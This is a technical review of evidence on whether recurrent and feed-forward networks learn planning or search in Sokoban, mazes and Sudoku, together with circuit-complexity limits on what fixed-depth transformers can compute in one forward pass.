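The ResNets compute more layers in sequence before the first move than DRC(3,3) does, so they are not DRC agents with some of the computation removed. DRC(3,3) computes 9 layers before its first move, and its total grows by 9 at each time step because it keeps its memory.

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3), layers so far | 9 | 18 | 27 | 36 | 45 | 54 |
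| Nine-block ResNet | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| 24-block ResNet | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 |

DRC(3,3) matches the depth of the nine-block ResNet at the third time step and exceeds that of the 24-block ResNet only at the sixth. Counting the two encoder layers in FAR AI's version would bring its total at the fifth step to 47 layers, still one short of the 24-block ResNet. These counts are a rough comparison, because a ConvLSTM layer does more than one convolution and the DRC also has a pool-and-inject shortcut. But even if each ConvLSTM layer counted as two convolutions, DRC(3,3) would need three time steps to exceed the deeper ResNet's depth.

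The comparison shows that a network without recurrence can build a plan in a few dozen untied layers, but not that a nine-layer ResNet could do the same. When Bush and colleagues gave DRC(3,3) five thinking steps, it had run 54 layers by its first real move, about as many as their ResNet runs on every move.

The 24-block network doesn't seem to have been short of depth either. Its box plan was most readable after about 20 convolutions and its player route after about 32, which leaves 16 more. We would expect this if fixed depth limits the length of problem a network can handle and Sokoban levels of this size fall below the limit. Longer levels would test this explanation, since fixed depth should start to hurt performance there, but neither appendix includes results for its ResNet on them.

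### Stacking layers or repeating them

DRC agents can apply nine layers per move in other ways. DRC(9,1) runs nine different layers once each, while DRC(1,9) runs a single layer nine times. If planning comes from repeating the same step, DRC(1,9) should do especially well.

After Bush and colleagues trained both agents for 100 million steps, DRC(9,1) solved 94.2% of unseen levels and DRC(1,9) solved 84.9%. Five thinking steps gave each agent 45 more layers of computation, which let DRC(9,1) solve an additional 5.3% of medium levels but DRC(1,9) only 0.8%. Extra serial depth was evidently not enough by itself. However, DRC(1,9) also has far fewer weights, and its single layer may be too small to implement a good planning step.

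Guez and colleagues had found much the same pattern. A network that repeated without stacking layers was less effective. DRC(9,1), which stacked layers without repeating, learned slowly at first but ended up close to DRC(3,3). When they trained on medium levels instead of ordinary ones, DRC(9,1) finished ahead of DRC(3,3), with 94% against 91.5% after a billion steps.

Probes and interventions gave evidence of plans in both nine-layer variants. In DRC(9,1), plans were clear only in layers 6 to 8 for the boxes and layers 8 and 9 for the player. This agent also took more moves to form a plan than DRC(3,3) or DRC(1,9). Its plan became more accurate with each thinking step, so it was using its memory to continue planning from one time step to the next.

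DRC(1,1) depends on that memory even more, since it runs just one recurrent layer per move. Taufeeque and colleagues' box probe scored 72.3% on this agent on medium levels, although a caption in the same appendix gives 60%. The probe predicted the next few pushes well but distant ones badly. Extra thinking steps improved the agent's plan and removed more than 60% of the cycles it walked early in levels, compared with about 75% for DRC(3,3). They also helped it solve more levels, but not levels with longer solutions, which suggests that its small size limited how far ahead it could plan. The nine-block ResNet, which is deeper but has no memory, outperformed it on medium levels.

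### Which parts of recurrence the controls remove

The word "recurrent" covers extra steps at test time, weight tying and carried memory. Here is what each network keeps.

| Network | Layers per move | Repeats layers within a move | Carries memory between moves | Can use thinking steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DRC(1,9) | 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DRC(9,1) | 9 | No | Yes | Yes |
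| DRC(1,1) | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nine-block ResNet | 27 | No | No | No |
| 24-block ResNet | 48 | No | No | No |

DRC(9,1) and DRC(1,1) remove weight tying only within a move, because they apply the same layers again at the next move. The ResNets remove all three properties. They still form plans that predict their moves, and in one case respond to edits of those plans, so none of the three properties seems necessary for a plan at this scale. This counts against the strong form of the barrier argument's third premise, that the planning depended on iteration.

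Recurrence may still make planning easier to learn or more reliable. The 17-point gap on medium levels is consistent with this, but the ResNet lacks all the properties that come with recurrence, so we can't tell which one is responsible. Guez and colleagues point to memory, noting that a ResNet can't save partly finished planning for the next move. Weight tying is just as plausible, and every network in the table that ties its weights also has memory. Training both an ordinary ResNet and one that applies a single block 24 times would help separate the two explanations.

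### From grids to transformers

All these agents are convolutional networks on a grid, so they share weights across squares instead of across layers. Once a ResNet layer has learned to extend a route to the right, it can do so anywhere on the board. Its filter also covers neighbouring squares by design. A transformer applies the same weights to every token too, but it has to learn which tokens represent neighbouring squares. The ResNet results show that a network can plan without repeating its layers, but they leave open whether a transformer would find a similar method in the same game.

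The natural experiment would be to train a transformer on Sokoban by reinforcement learning and then examine it with the same probes and interventions. A limited search found no published example, though researchers have examined transformers trained on graphs and mazes by other means. The nearest case was in *SEED* (2026), which reports a method for training language-model agents on feedback from their own attempts. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small transformer that takes images and text, solved 82.0% of 6-by-6 Sokoban levels after training. This shows that a transformer can learn to play small levels well. But the experiment measured only success, so it doesn't show whether the model had a plan within a single forward pass, especially as a language model may also work through a puzzle in writing.

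## Do recurrent maze solvers learn an algorithm that scales with the problem?

Maze experiments, unlike the Sokoban ones, have compared a network that repeats one block of layers with an otherwise identical network that gives every block its own weights. They used deep-thinking networks, recurrent convolutional networks that are trained on easy puzzles and then run for more iterations on hard ones. A deep-thinking network marks the whole route at once instead of moving through the maze, so it carries no memory from move to move. It therefore has only two of the three properties that "recurrent" can refer to: shared weights and the option of extra steps at test time.

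### How a deep-thinking network solves a maze

The network receives a picture of a maze with the start and goal marked in colour. It has to classify each square as on or off the route, and one wrong square makes the whole answer wrong. Training compares the output with the correct route, so it doesn't involve reinforcement learning.

An encoder *p* turns the picture *x* into a set of numbers for each square. A block *r* of four convolutional layers then updates these numbers, and the network applies this block *m* times. Finally, an output head *h* of three layers gives a yes or no for each square:

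*f*(*x*; *m*) = *h*(*r*ᵐ(*p*(*x*)))

Here *r*ᵐ means *r* applied *m* times. With a one-layer encoder, the serial depth is 4*m* + 4 layers, so 20 iterations make 84 layers. The feed-forward version replaces the repeated block with *m* different blocks, so it has the same depth and far more weights but can't be run for extra iterations. Both versions accept mazes of any size because they apply the same filters at every position in the image.

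Maze sizes in this research count walls as well as corridors, so a 9 by 9 maze has only 25 cells. The program that generates the standard mazes never makes loops, so exactly one route connects any two points, which strongly affects what the networks learn.

Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth*, trained recurrent and feed-forward networks on 9 by 9, 11 by 11 and 13 by 13 mazes, and tested each network on new mazes of the size it had trained on. At depths from 8 to 44 layers, the recurrent networks did almost exactly as well as the feed-forward ones. For example, with filters spaced out to cover a wider area, the recurrent network solved 75.1% of small mazes at 8 layers and 95.2% at 20, compared with 75.6% and 95.0% for the feed-forward network.

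Extra depth helped both the recurrent and the ordinary networks. Eight ordinary layers are enough for the numbers computed for a square to depend on the whole of a 9 by 9 maze, and twelve are enough for a 13 by 13 one, but accuracy kept rising beyond 20 layers. So the extra layers did more than let information travel further. Solving a maze seems to require a series of steps, and at the training size, sharing weights between those steps made little difference.

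### Running for longer on a bigger maze

The two kinds of network perform differently when the test mazes are bigger than the training mazes. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained networks on 9 by 9 mazes and tested them on 13 by 13 ones. The first comparison used networks of equal depth, so the recurrent networks got no extra iterations. The table shows the percentage of large mazes solved.

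| Depth in layers | 20 | 24 | 28 | 36 | 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 12.7 | 14.0 | 20.0 | 23.0 | 29.7 |
| Feed-forward | 7.9 | 12.4 | 14.7 | 17.7 | 22.5 |

The networks differ only in whether their blocks share weights, so the recurrent networks' modest advantage on larger mazes comes from weight tying. Running extra iterations helps more. A recurrent network trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the large mazes, and more than 70% when run for 5 more iterations.

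Extra depth did not let feed-forward networks match recurrent ones when Schwarzschild and colleagues tested both on a simpler problem. In this problem, the network reads a string of ones and zeros and reports, at each position, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. After training on 32-digit strings, recurrent networks given extra iterations solved more than 90% of longer test strings. Feed-forward networks of up to 528 layers fitted the training strings well, but the best of them, which wasn't the deepest, solved only 53% of 40-digit strings. More layers did not help because each layer had learned its own operation for 32-digit strings, and training had not taught the spare layers to continue the count on longer ones.

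Running the recurrent networks for too long could also undo a correct answer. In one maze, the output was right at iteration 7, but a few squares had flipped by iteration 9. The researchers dealt with this by using the most confident output from any iteration. That works for a few extra iterations but not for thousands.

### Two repairs

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, named this problem overthinking and made two changes to prevent it.

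The first change, called recall, gives the block the original maze at every iteration, along with its own previous output. In the earlier design, the network received the maze only at the start, so any error in its internal copy stayed there and carried into later iterations. With recall, the block can use the original maze to correct these errors.

The second change is to the training loss. The researchers ran the network for a random number of iterations *n*, then for another random number *k*, and adjusted the weights according to the error at the end, without tracing that error back through the first *n* iterations. They combined this "progressive loss" with the ordinary loss, measured after 30 iterations. A network could do well on the ordinary loss by learning behaviour that only works at a particular iteration, such as tidying up the answer at the thirtieth. Under the progressive loss,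 it can't rely on where it is in the sequence, so it has to learn a step that improves the answer from wherever it starts.

All the networks in the next table trained on 9 by 9 mazes. The feed-forward network has as many layers as a recurrent one run for 30 iterations. Each figure is the highest percentage of mazes solved at any number of iterations.

| Network | 13 by 13 mazes | 59 by 59 mazes |
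|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 38.2 | 0 |
| Recurrent, neither change | 85.6 | 0 |
| Recurrent, progressive loss only | 86.1 | 0 |
| Recurrent, recall only | 99.9 | 82.7 |
| Recurrent, both changes | 99.9 | 97.3 |

The averages exclude networks that failed to reach 99% accuracy on the training mazes, including one in five of those with recall. The repaired networks needed nearly 1,000 iterations to reach their best score on 59 by 59 mazes, more than 30 times as many as they ran in training. With 2,000 iterations, they solved 74 of 100 201 by 201 mazes, and 20 of the 26 failures had a single wrong square.

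Bansal and colleagues also show one solved maze of 801 by 801 squares. The main text lists 20,000 iterations for it, and the appendix lists 10,000. Both list a depth of 100,004 layers, which matches 20,000 iterations because recall adds a fifth layer to each one.

The feed-forward network solves none of the 59 by 59 mazes, but this may be because it has too few layers. Information in these networks moves one square per layer, and this one has about 124 layers. If it solves mazes by passing a signal along the corridors, it can't follow a path several hundred squares long, whatever it has learned. The 13 by 13 comparison is fairer because the network has plenty of layers for mazes of that size. It still solves only 38.2% of them.

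Several tests show that the learned step is robust. The researchers let a repaired network work on one maze for 50 iterations, then replaced its internal state with one from a different maze. The network returned to the correct route for the original maze in nearly every case, whereas networks without recall never did. It also recovered after its state was set to zeros. When the researchers moved the goal two steps closer to the start, the network corrected its answer within a few iterations.

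Good results on larger mazes don't guarantee that a method will keep scaling, though. In a preliminary experiment with a different loss, which penalised slow solutions, the networks solved 93.8% of 33 by 33 mazes but none of the 59 by 59 ones. The Sokoban agent failed similarly on long zig-zag levels, where its learned step also stopped working after enough repetitions.

### Dead-end filling or breadth-first search?

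A network that solves mazes 20 times as wide as the ones it was trained on has presumably learned some general procedure. Two well-known candidates are breadth-first search and dead-end filling.

Breadth-first search starts at one end of the maze. In each round, it visits every unvisited square next to those it reached in the previous round and records which square led to each new one. When it reaches the goal, it traces these records back to the start. It counts as search in the sense used here because it explores several partial routes at once and keeps the first one to reach the goal.

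Dead-end filling solves a maze without comparing routes. It repeatedly closes squares that have only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal, and the squares left open are the solution.

In a small example maze, the route runs from the start S through A and B to the goal G. A side branch leads down from A to C and then right to D, and a wall separates D from B above it.

| Round | Dead-end filling closes | Breadth-first search reaches |
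|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | A |
| 2 | C | B and C |
| 3 | nothing | G and D |

Both procedures end with the same route, S–A–B–G, but one works inward from the tips of the dead ends and the other works outward from the start. We can therefore tell which one a network uses from the intermediate stages, but not from the final route.

Now suppose we remove the wall between B and D, so that A, B, D and C form a loop. Breadth-first search still finds S–A–B–G, because that path takes three steps and the detour through C and D takes five. Dead-end filling closes no squares, because every square on the loop now has at least two open neighbours, so its answer includes the whole loop. Mazes with loops therefore provide a second test, and this one needs only the network's output.

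The first evidence came from the network's intermediate outputs. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about work at FAR AI in February 2023, trained the Bansal network on 9 by 9 mazes, ran it on a 33 by 33 maze and plotted its output over 40 iterations. The start and goal received positive values and the dead ends negative ones, and both spread along the corridors. At a junction, the values stopped until all but one of the branches had filled. The junction then became positive if one of the incoming values was positive, and otherwise became negative and passed that value on. In a maze without loops, this process cannot get stuck.

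That is a plausible reading of a picture of one maze. *NeuralSolver* (2024) includes images that suggest something similar about a different recurrent solver. In a 61 by 61 maze, the network's state stops changing first in the dead ends and last near the player.

The second test, with loops, gives much stronger evidence. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) wrote a dead-end-filling program and compared its output with the Bansal network's on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops. The outputs matched on 98.8% of the mazes. They matched even when the answer was wrong, because the network and the program both left loops in the route, a mistake that breadth-first search would not make.

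This result matters for the inference from toy networks to learned search, because the most impressive case of a network extending its method to larger problems uses a method that doesn't compare candidates. The network was studied as a possible example of a mesa-optimizer. The FAR AI post concludes that it was "technically a learned optimizer", because it can connect any two points, but too limited to be much use for studying more capable optimizers. Calling it an optimizer at all seems generous under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because dead-end filling isn't a search. The Sokoban agent is a better example, since it chooses between routes. The FAR AI post describes the maze result as the start of the research that led to the Sokoban work.

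### What breaks the maze solver

Knutson and colleagues varied three features of the test mazes separately. They also tested an implicit network, which solves for a state that its repeated block would leave unchanged instead of running for a set number of iterations.

The Bansal network solved every test maze up to 99 by 99 when run for 3,000 iterations. The implicit network's accuracy began to fall on mazes larger than 59 by 59. More iterations usually improved accuracy and never reduced it.

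Accuracy fell steeply for both networks when the mazes contained loops. Running the Bansal network for more than 30 iterations made no difference, as expected if it works by filling dead ends and has none left to fill by then.

In the training mazes, the start was always at a dead end. When the start could have several open neighbours, accuracy on 9 by 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% for the Bansal network and from 100% to 94% for the implicit network. The networks did worse the more open neighbours the start had. The failure rate stayed roughly constant as the mazes grew.

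The start-position result is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that the network learned dead-end filling, because the textbook procedure would solve these mazes. The network must therefore have learned something that matches dead-end filling under its training conditions but differs from it elsewhere. It can solve a maze a hundred times the area of its training mazes, yet it fails on more than a quarter of small mazes after a change to the start position that looks trivial to a person.

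Knutson and colleagues suggest that the failures may come from goal misgeneralization, the problem that Hubinger and colleagues illustrated with red doors. On the training mazes, "mark the shortest route" and "mark whatever isn't on a dead-end branch" give the same answer. But learning the wrong procedure would be enough to explain the failures, even if the network doesn't represent a goal.

The researchers tried the obvious remedy of training on mazes with loops. Removing each wall with a probability of 1% created very few loops, but even these greatly improved overall accuracy. However, the new networks were worse at extending their method to larger mazes, and the researchers could not match their behaviour to any known algorithm. Scaling was therefore less reliable in the version of the task that would tell us most about search, since finding the shortest route through a maze with loops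 involves choosing between routes.

### Do the iterations settle?

Bansal and colleagues attributed their network's stability to convergence to a fixed point, a state that the block no longer changes. They had seen the changes between iterations shrink as the network ran. But Knutson and colleagues looked much later, at iterations 3,001 to 3,400, and found that the state alternated between two points in 79 of 100 mazes measuring 9 by 9. It settled at a single point in only 15. In 59 by 59 mazes, it alternated between two points in 98 of 100 cases and between two closed loops in the other two.

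This did not affect accuracy. The network can alternate between two states forever and still give the right answer if the output head turns both into the same route. A rule that stops the network when its state stops changing would therefore often let it run forever. The implicit network settled every time but solved fewer of the large mazes, so settling doesn't show that a network has solved the problem.

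### The small recursive models of 2025

Two small models from 2025 applied the same idea to transformers and attracted a lot of attention for solving hard puzzles with very few parameters. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), by Wang and colleagues, has 27 million parameters and two transformer modules, one fast and one slow. The fast module updates its state several times, using the puzzle and the slow module's state as inputs, and then the slow module updates once. Several of these cycles make up a segment, and the model runs for up to 16 segments. Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaces the two modules with a single two-layer network. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes this network as alternately updating a working state and an answer. Both models are looped transformers built for puzzles instead of text, although one version of TRM doesn't use attention.

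Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, tested whether HRM needs its two-level design. On Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudokus, they compared the published model with four models they trained themselves. An ordinary transformer that applied its eight layers 16 times slightly outperformed HRM. A transformer that ran only once did much worse, getting more than 30 of the 81 squares wrong. The hierarchy was apparently unnecessary, but Rodrigues and Kang conclude that recurrence is necessary.

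The second conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. Rodrigues and Kang gave the networks roughly equal numbers of parameters but different depths. Eight layers applied 16 times make 128 layers in sequence, while a one-pass transformer with a similar number of parameters has only a small fraction of that. The comparison shows that a shallow transformer can't solve these Sudokus in one pass. Finding out what an untied transformer of 128 layers would do requires comparing networks of equal depth, as the maze researchers did.

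Running more iterations than were used in training also helps. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran TRM on 1,000 especially hard Sudokus for 512 steps instead of the usual 16. The share solved rose from 59.2% to 87.5% for the version with attention, and from 74.4% to 91.9% for the version without. In the attention version, the puzzles that needed extra time took a median of 62 steps. Once solved, they nearly always stayed solved, and the few whose answers briefly became wrong were correct again by the end.

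In these cases, the model seems to reach the answer abruptly. For 99.3% of the late solutions, one of the model's two states changed more at the solving step than at any earlier step, and then its rate of change dropped sharply. This looks different from dead-end filling, where each round makes a little visible progress.

The mazes needed much less time. Krishna and colleagues report that TRM solved most of its 30 by 30 mazes in the first few steps, and Rodrigues and Kang found that HRM's maze solutions were mostly stable after the first update of the slow module. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, also found that the hidden states changed mostly in the first step on mazes but over several steps on Sudoku. This may be because attention can connect distant squares in a single layer, whereas a convolutional network has to pass information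 square by square. But even the first update involves several runs through the fast module, so the route doesn't appear in a single layer.

Some of these mazes have more than one valid route, so dead-end filling alone would not solve them, and these analyses don't identify the method that does. Rodrigues and Kang describe HRM as repeatedly refining one solution, which is not obviously a search through several. Their linear probes correctly classified whether HRM's final state contained a valid route in 95.7% of mazes, but removing the directions the probes used had no more effect than removing random ones. The Sokoban agents' plans passed this kind of causal test, so the Sokoban findings are stronger evidence about mechanism.

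Some evidence also suggests that these models haven't learned a general Sudoku procedure. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) gave HRM complete Sudokus with only one row or one square blanked out. The model kept a correct answer stable only about 75% of the time, and occasionally failed throughout with a single square missing. Any procedure that applied the rules of Sudoku would fill in that square at once. HRM failed on puzzles much easier than those it had trained on, whereas deep-thinking networks usually solve smaller problems in fewer iterations.

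HRM and TRM can also get stuck. Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026) found in *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* that, on several kinds of puzzle, TRM falls into wrong answers that further iterations don't fix. They also found that adding random noise to its state at each step lets it escape. A stuck model's state can still change a lot, as it did in Krishna and colleagues' experiment for puzzles that were still unsolved after 512 steps.

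### How much does recurrence help at the training size?

All the Sudoku experiments used the same grid size, so they show that extra steps helped with hard puzzles of a familiar size, but they don't test larger puzzles. The results fit the idea that some problems need more serial steps than the model was allowed. Without a comparison to an untied network of equal depth, though, they can't show that the steps have to repeat the same block.

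Schwarzschild and colleagues also trained networks to find the best move in chess puzzles, where sharing weights more clearly helped with problems of familiar difficulty. On new puzzles no harder than those used in training, the recurrent networks found the best move in 92% of cases and the feed-forward networks in 84%. Sharing weights can evidently improve learning even when the network doesn't have to extrapolate, perhaps because a network with fewer separate weights is less able to memorise its training puzzles.

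Recurrent networks have no clear advantage on mazes of the size used in training. Every kind of network that Bansal and colleagues trained, including the feed-forward one, solved at least 99.7% of new 9 by 9 mazes. When Schwarzschild and colleagues trained recurrent and feed-forward networks on 13 by 13 mazes, both kinds solved more than 97% of new ones. But the feed-forward network had to train on the larger mazes, while the repaired recurrent network could train on 9 by 9 mazes and solve larger ones by running for longer.

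## What can a fixed-depth transformer compute in one forward pass?

A repaired deep-thinking network can solve a bigger maze by running for longer. A fixed-depth transformer does the same number of steps in sequence whether its prompt has ten words or ten thousand. Theorists have worked out fairly precisely how this limits what a transformer can compute, but their results are easy to misread because "a transformer can solve this problem" can mean three things: that some setting of the weights gives the right answers up to a certain input size, that a single setting gives the right answers at every size, or that training finds such a setting. The best-known limits concern solving a problem at every size.

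### A transformer as a shallow circuit

Complexity theorists use circuits to study parallel computation. A circuit passes bits through gates that compute simple functions such as AND, OR and NOT. A majority gate takes any number of inputs and outputs 1 if more than half of them are 1. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so theorists consider families with one circuit for each length *n*. TC0 is the class of problems that such a family can solve with majority gates, using circuits that have the same depth at every length and whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. Despite the constant depth, TC0 includes multiplication, division and sorting.

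Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that fixed-depth transformers can solve only problems in TC0 if they store each number in roughly log *n* bits, where *n* is the number of tokens. That is enough to count to *n* or to point to any other token, but not enough to pack the whole input into one number. The proof replaces each part of the transformer with a small circuit:

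1. A function that reads *c* log *n* bits has only *n*ᶜ possible inputs. A circuit can therefore store the answer to every one of them in a lookup table. The table is three gates deep, whatever the function.
2. In the attention step, a token compares itself with the other tokens. Each comparison involves two short strings of bits, so a lookup table can do it, and all the tables can work at the same time.
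3. The token then adds up a weighted value from each of the others. Majority gates can add *n* numbers in constant depth.
4. One more lookup table does the work of the small network that processes each token separately.

With 1,000 tokens, log *n* is about 10 bits, so a table for one such number has about 1,000 rows and a table for comparing two has about a million. These circuits are enormous, but their size is still a fixed power of *n*. If adding the numbers takes depth *a*, each layer of the transformer takes depth 9 + 2*a*, and *d* layers take

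3 + (9 + 2*a*)*d*

The input length doesn't appear in this formula. A longer prompt makes the circuit wider but no deeper.

Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to the fact that transformers process all the tokens of a text in parallel, which is also what makes them practical to train. They speculate that any equally parallel architecture would have similar limits. The argument also applies to a recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of rounds, because its depth is constant too. In theory, recurrence gives an advantage only when the number of rounds grows with the input.

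### Which limits depend on conjectures

Transformers stay inside TC0, so to show that they fail at a particular problem, it is enough to show that the problem is outside TC0. Complexity theorists usually argue for this with complete problems. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a simple procedure can translate every other problem in the class into it. If TC0 contained a problem that is complete for some class, it would contain the whole class.

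The table lists some complete problems. Each class contains all the classes above it.

| Problem | Complete for | Fixed-depth transformers must fail on some large inputs unless |
|---|---|---|
| Combining a list of even permutations of five objects | NC1 (circuits of logarithmic depth) | TC0 = NC1 |
| Reachability in an undirected graph | L (logarithmic memory) | TC0 = L |
| Reachability in a directed graph | NL (logarithmic memory, with guessing) | TC0 = NL |
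| Drawing conclusions from simple if–then rules | P (polynomial time) | TC0 = P |
| Finding values that make a logical formula true | NP (solutions that are quick to check) | TC0 = NP |
| Planning in general | PSPACE (polynomial memory, any amount of time) | No exception |

Most complexity theorists expect TC0 to be smaller than all of these classes, but nobody has proved it for any class from NC1 to NP. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, the limits in the other rows follow. The limit for PSPACE needs no conjecture, because transformers of this kind can solve only problems in L, and the space hierarchy theorem shows that PSPACE contains problems that L does not. Accordingly, Merrill and Sabharwal list AI planning among the things transformers can't do without stating an assumption, but they state one for satisfiability and most of the others.

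All of these limits are asymptotic. They apply once the input is large enough, but we can't tell from them how large that is. At any single input size, a big enough circuit can store every answer, so a transformer could solve small cases of any problem in the table without contradicting the theory. Merrill and Sabharwal make this caveat themselves.

### Two-way corridors and one-way moves

Of the problems in the table, the two reachability problems most resemble maze solving. Both involve deciding whether a path leads from one given point to another in a graph, which is a set of points joined by links. In an undirected graph, every link can be followed in both directions, like a corridor, while in a directed graph some links can be followed in only one.

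Sokoban involves both undirected and directed reachability. The player can retrace any walk that doesn't push a box, so whether one square can be reached from another without pushing is an undirected problem. Some pushes can't be undone, so the graph of board positions is directed.

A computer with enough memory for only a few locations can solve the undirected problem, however large the graph, so that problem is in L. For the directed problem, the known method with so little memory relies on guessing each step correctly, which puts the problem in NL. Nobody knows whether guessing lets such a computer solve more problems, so L and NL may be the same. Breadth-first search solves both problems in polynomial time, but it has to store every point it has visited.

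### Joining short paths into long ones

Breadth-first search needs 64 rounds to find a path of 64 steps. If a transformer ran this search with a fixed number of layers per round, its depth would limit it to fairly short paths. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) uses a much faster method that joins existing paths end to end.

The method starts with a table that records, for each pair of points, whether a link leads from the first to the second. Each round has two parts, and each part takes one transformer layer:

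1. For every three points *i*, *k* and *j*, check whether the table already has a path from *i* to *k* and one from *k* to *j*.
2. Mark *i* and *j* as connected if at least one midpoint *k* passed the check.

Suppose a corridor runs through A, B, C, D and E. At first, the table records only that A reaches B, B reaches C and so on. After one round, it records that A reaches C, with B as the midpoint, and that C reaches E. After two rounds, it records that A reaches E, with C as the midpoint. Each round doubles the maximum path length the table covers, so six rounds are enough for 64 steps, and log₂ *n* rounds, rounded up, are enough for any graph with *n* points.

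The full construction uses 17 layers to work out which pair or triple of points each token stands for and to fill in the first table. It then uses two layers per round and one to read off the answer, for a total of 18 + 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉ layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. It works for both directed and undirected graphs. Each round uses the same two layers, so a looped transformer could run the method on graphs of any size by adding rounds. A standard transformer can run each round in separate layers, so its depth limits the size of graph it can handle this way.

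The construction depends on other favorable conditions, none of which hold when a language model reads a description of a maze. The input must list all *n*² possible links, one token each, followed by *n*³ blank padding tokens, which add no information but give the network somewhere to store its result for each triple. Some attention heads must be able to look at later tokens, which a standard language model can't do. Attention must also put all its weight on the best-matching tokens.

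### How far the layers reach

Allowing for the rounding, Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer with *d* layers can solve reachability if the number of points satisfies

*n* ≤ 2^((*d* − 20)/2)

Two extra layers double the size of the graph. The next table gives the bound for several depths, along with the number of tokens the construction requires.

| Layers | Points covered | Tokens listing the links | Padding tokens |
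|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64 | 4,096 | 262,144 |
| 40 | 1,024 | About 1 million | About 1 billion |
| 60 | About 1 million | About 10¹² | About 10¹⁸ |
| 80 | About 1 billion | About 10¹⁸ | About 10²⁷ |

The same paper's introduction gives 128 points for 32 layers and 2.1 billion for 80, because it uses the exact layer count instead of the simplified bound.

A standard Sokoban level has 64 playable squares inside its outer wall. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, have 32 layers in the small version and 80 in the 70-billion-parameter version. Even 32 layers are enough for this construction to determine whether the player can walk between any two squares. So depth alone doesn't prevent a transformer from doing the kind of path-finding that the toy networks do on boards of this size. The number of tokens is a more serious obstacle, at least for this construction.

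### Paying with width instead of tokens

Other constructions need fewer tokens but wider layers. In *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms*, Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues (2024) sorted graph problems by how many layers they need and how many numbers the network must store for each token. In their table, *N* is the total number of points and links in the graph, and ε can be any fixed positive number.

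| Family | Examples | Layers | Numbers stored per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Counting points, checking whether a link exists | 1 | Order of log *N* |
| Parallelizable | Undirected reachability, detecting a cycle | Order of log *N* | Order of *N*^ε |
| Search | Directed reachability, shortest path | Order of log *N* | Order of *N*^(1/2 + ε) |

"Search" here refers to a family of problems that a transformer could solve without generating and comparing plans. Sanford and colleagues also show that, if an unproved conjecture about parallel computers is true, parallelizable problems require logarithmic depth unless the network is much wider. Their model lets the small network that processes each token compute any function, so real transformers may need more layers than their results suggest.

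They left open whether padding tokens could replace the extra width that directed reachability seems to need. The doubling construction appears to show that they can, since it handles directed graphs with a fixed width and *n*³ padding tokens.

With enough width, a few layers can find long paths through a graph. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified transformer in which each token represents one point and stores an entry for every other point. Suppose each token already records every point within *k* steps of its own. Attention can match two tokens if both record some third point, so their points may be up to 2*k* steps apart. One token then copies the other's record, which adds another *k* steps. Each layer therefore triples the reach, and *L* layers cover paths of up to 3^*L* steps. Four layers reach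 81 steps, more than any shortest path through 64 squares can need.

Ye and colleagues also proved that 3^*L* is an exact limit for this design when its weights aren't negative. For any such weights, the network fails on some graph with a path one step longer. The two- and three-layer networks they trained were over 99% accurate for points up to 9 and 27 steps apart, respectively, and unreliable beyond that.

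Width can't replace depth indefinitely. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth transformer stays in TC0 even if its width grows as a power of the input length. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) also considers running a transformer many times in parallel, on undirected graphs where a starting point is connected to exactly one of two targets. If TC0 doesn't contain L, a majority vote over many short runs can do little better than chance at picking the connected target on large graphs.

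### From squares to positions

Walking from one square to another is a tiny part of Sokoban. To search the game exhaustively, a network would have to consider arrangements of the whole board. Four identical boxes fit on 64 squares in 635,376 ways, and each arrangement leaves 60 squares for the player, so a board without inner walls has about 38 million positions. Inner walls reduce the number.

The doubling method would still need only 26 rounds, because log₂ of 38 million is just over 25. That takes 70 layers, fewer than the larger Llama model has. But the method saves steps by considering every pair of positions and every possible midpoint at once, which is infeasible for a graph this large. Listing the possible links between positions would take about 10¹⁵ tokens, and the padding would take more than 10²². The transformer would also have to work out which positions are linked, because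 its input shows one board, not the graph of all positions.

None of this shows that a transformer can't plan in Sokoban. The toy agents plan routes for individual boxes rather than examining 38 million positions, and so do the networks without recurrence. This is much closer to reachability among 64 squares than to a search of every position, though the agents also have to deal with boxes that get in each other's way. No theorem covers this intermediate problem. How well a network does on it depends on which shortcuts the network learns and how often they work.

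The difficulty of larger levels depends on the number of boxes. With four boxes, the locations of the player and the boxes define a position, so a board with *m* squares has at most *m*⁵ positions. Solving the level is then directed reachability on a graph of size polynomial in *m*, which places the problem in NL. If the number of boxes grows with the board, the number of positions can grow exponentially.

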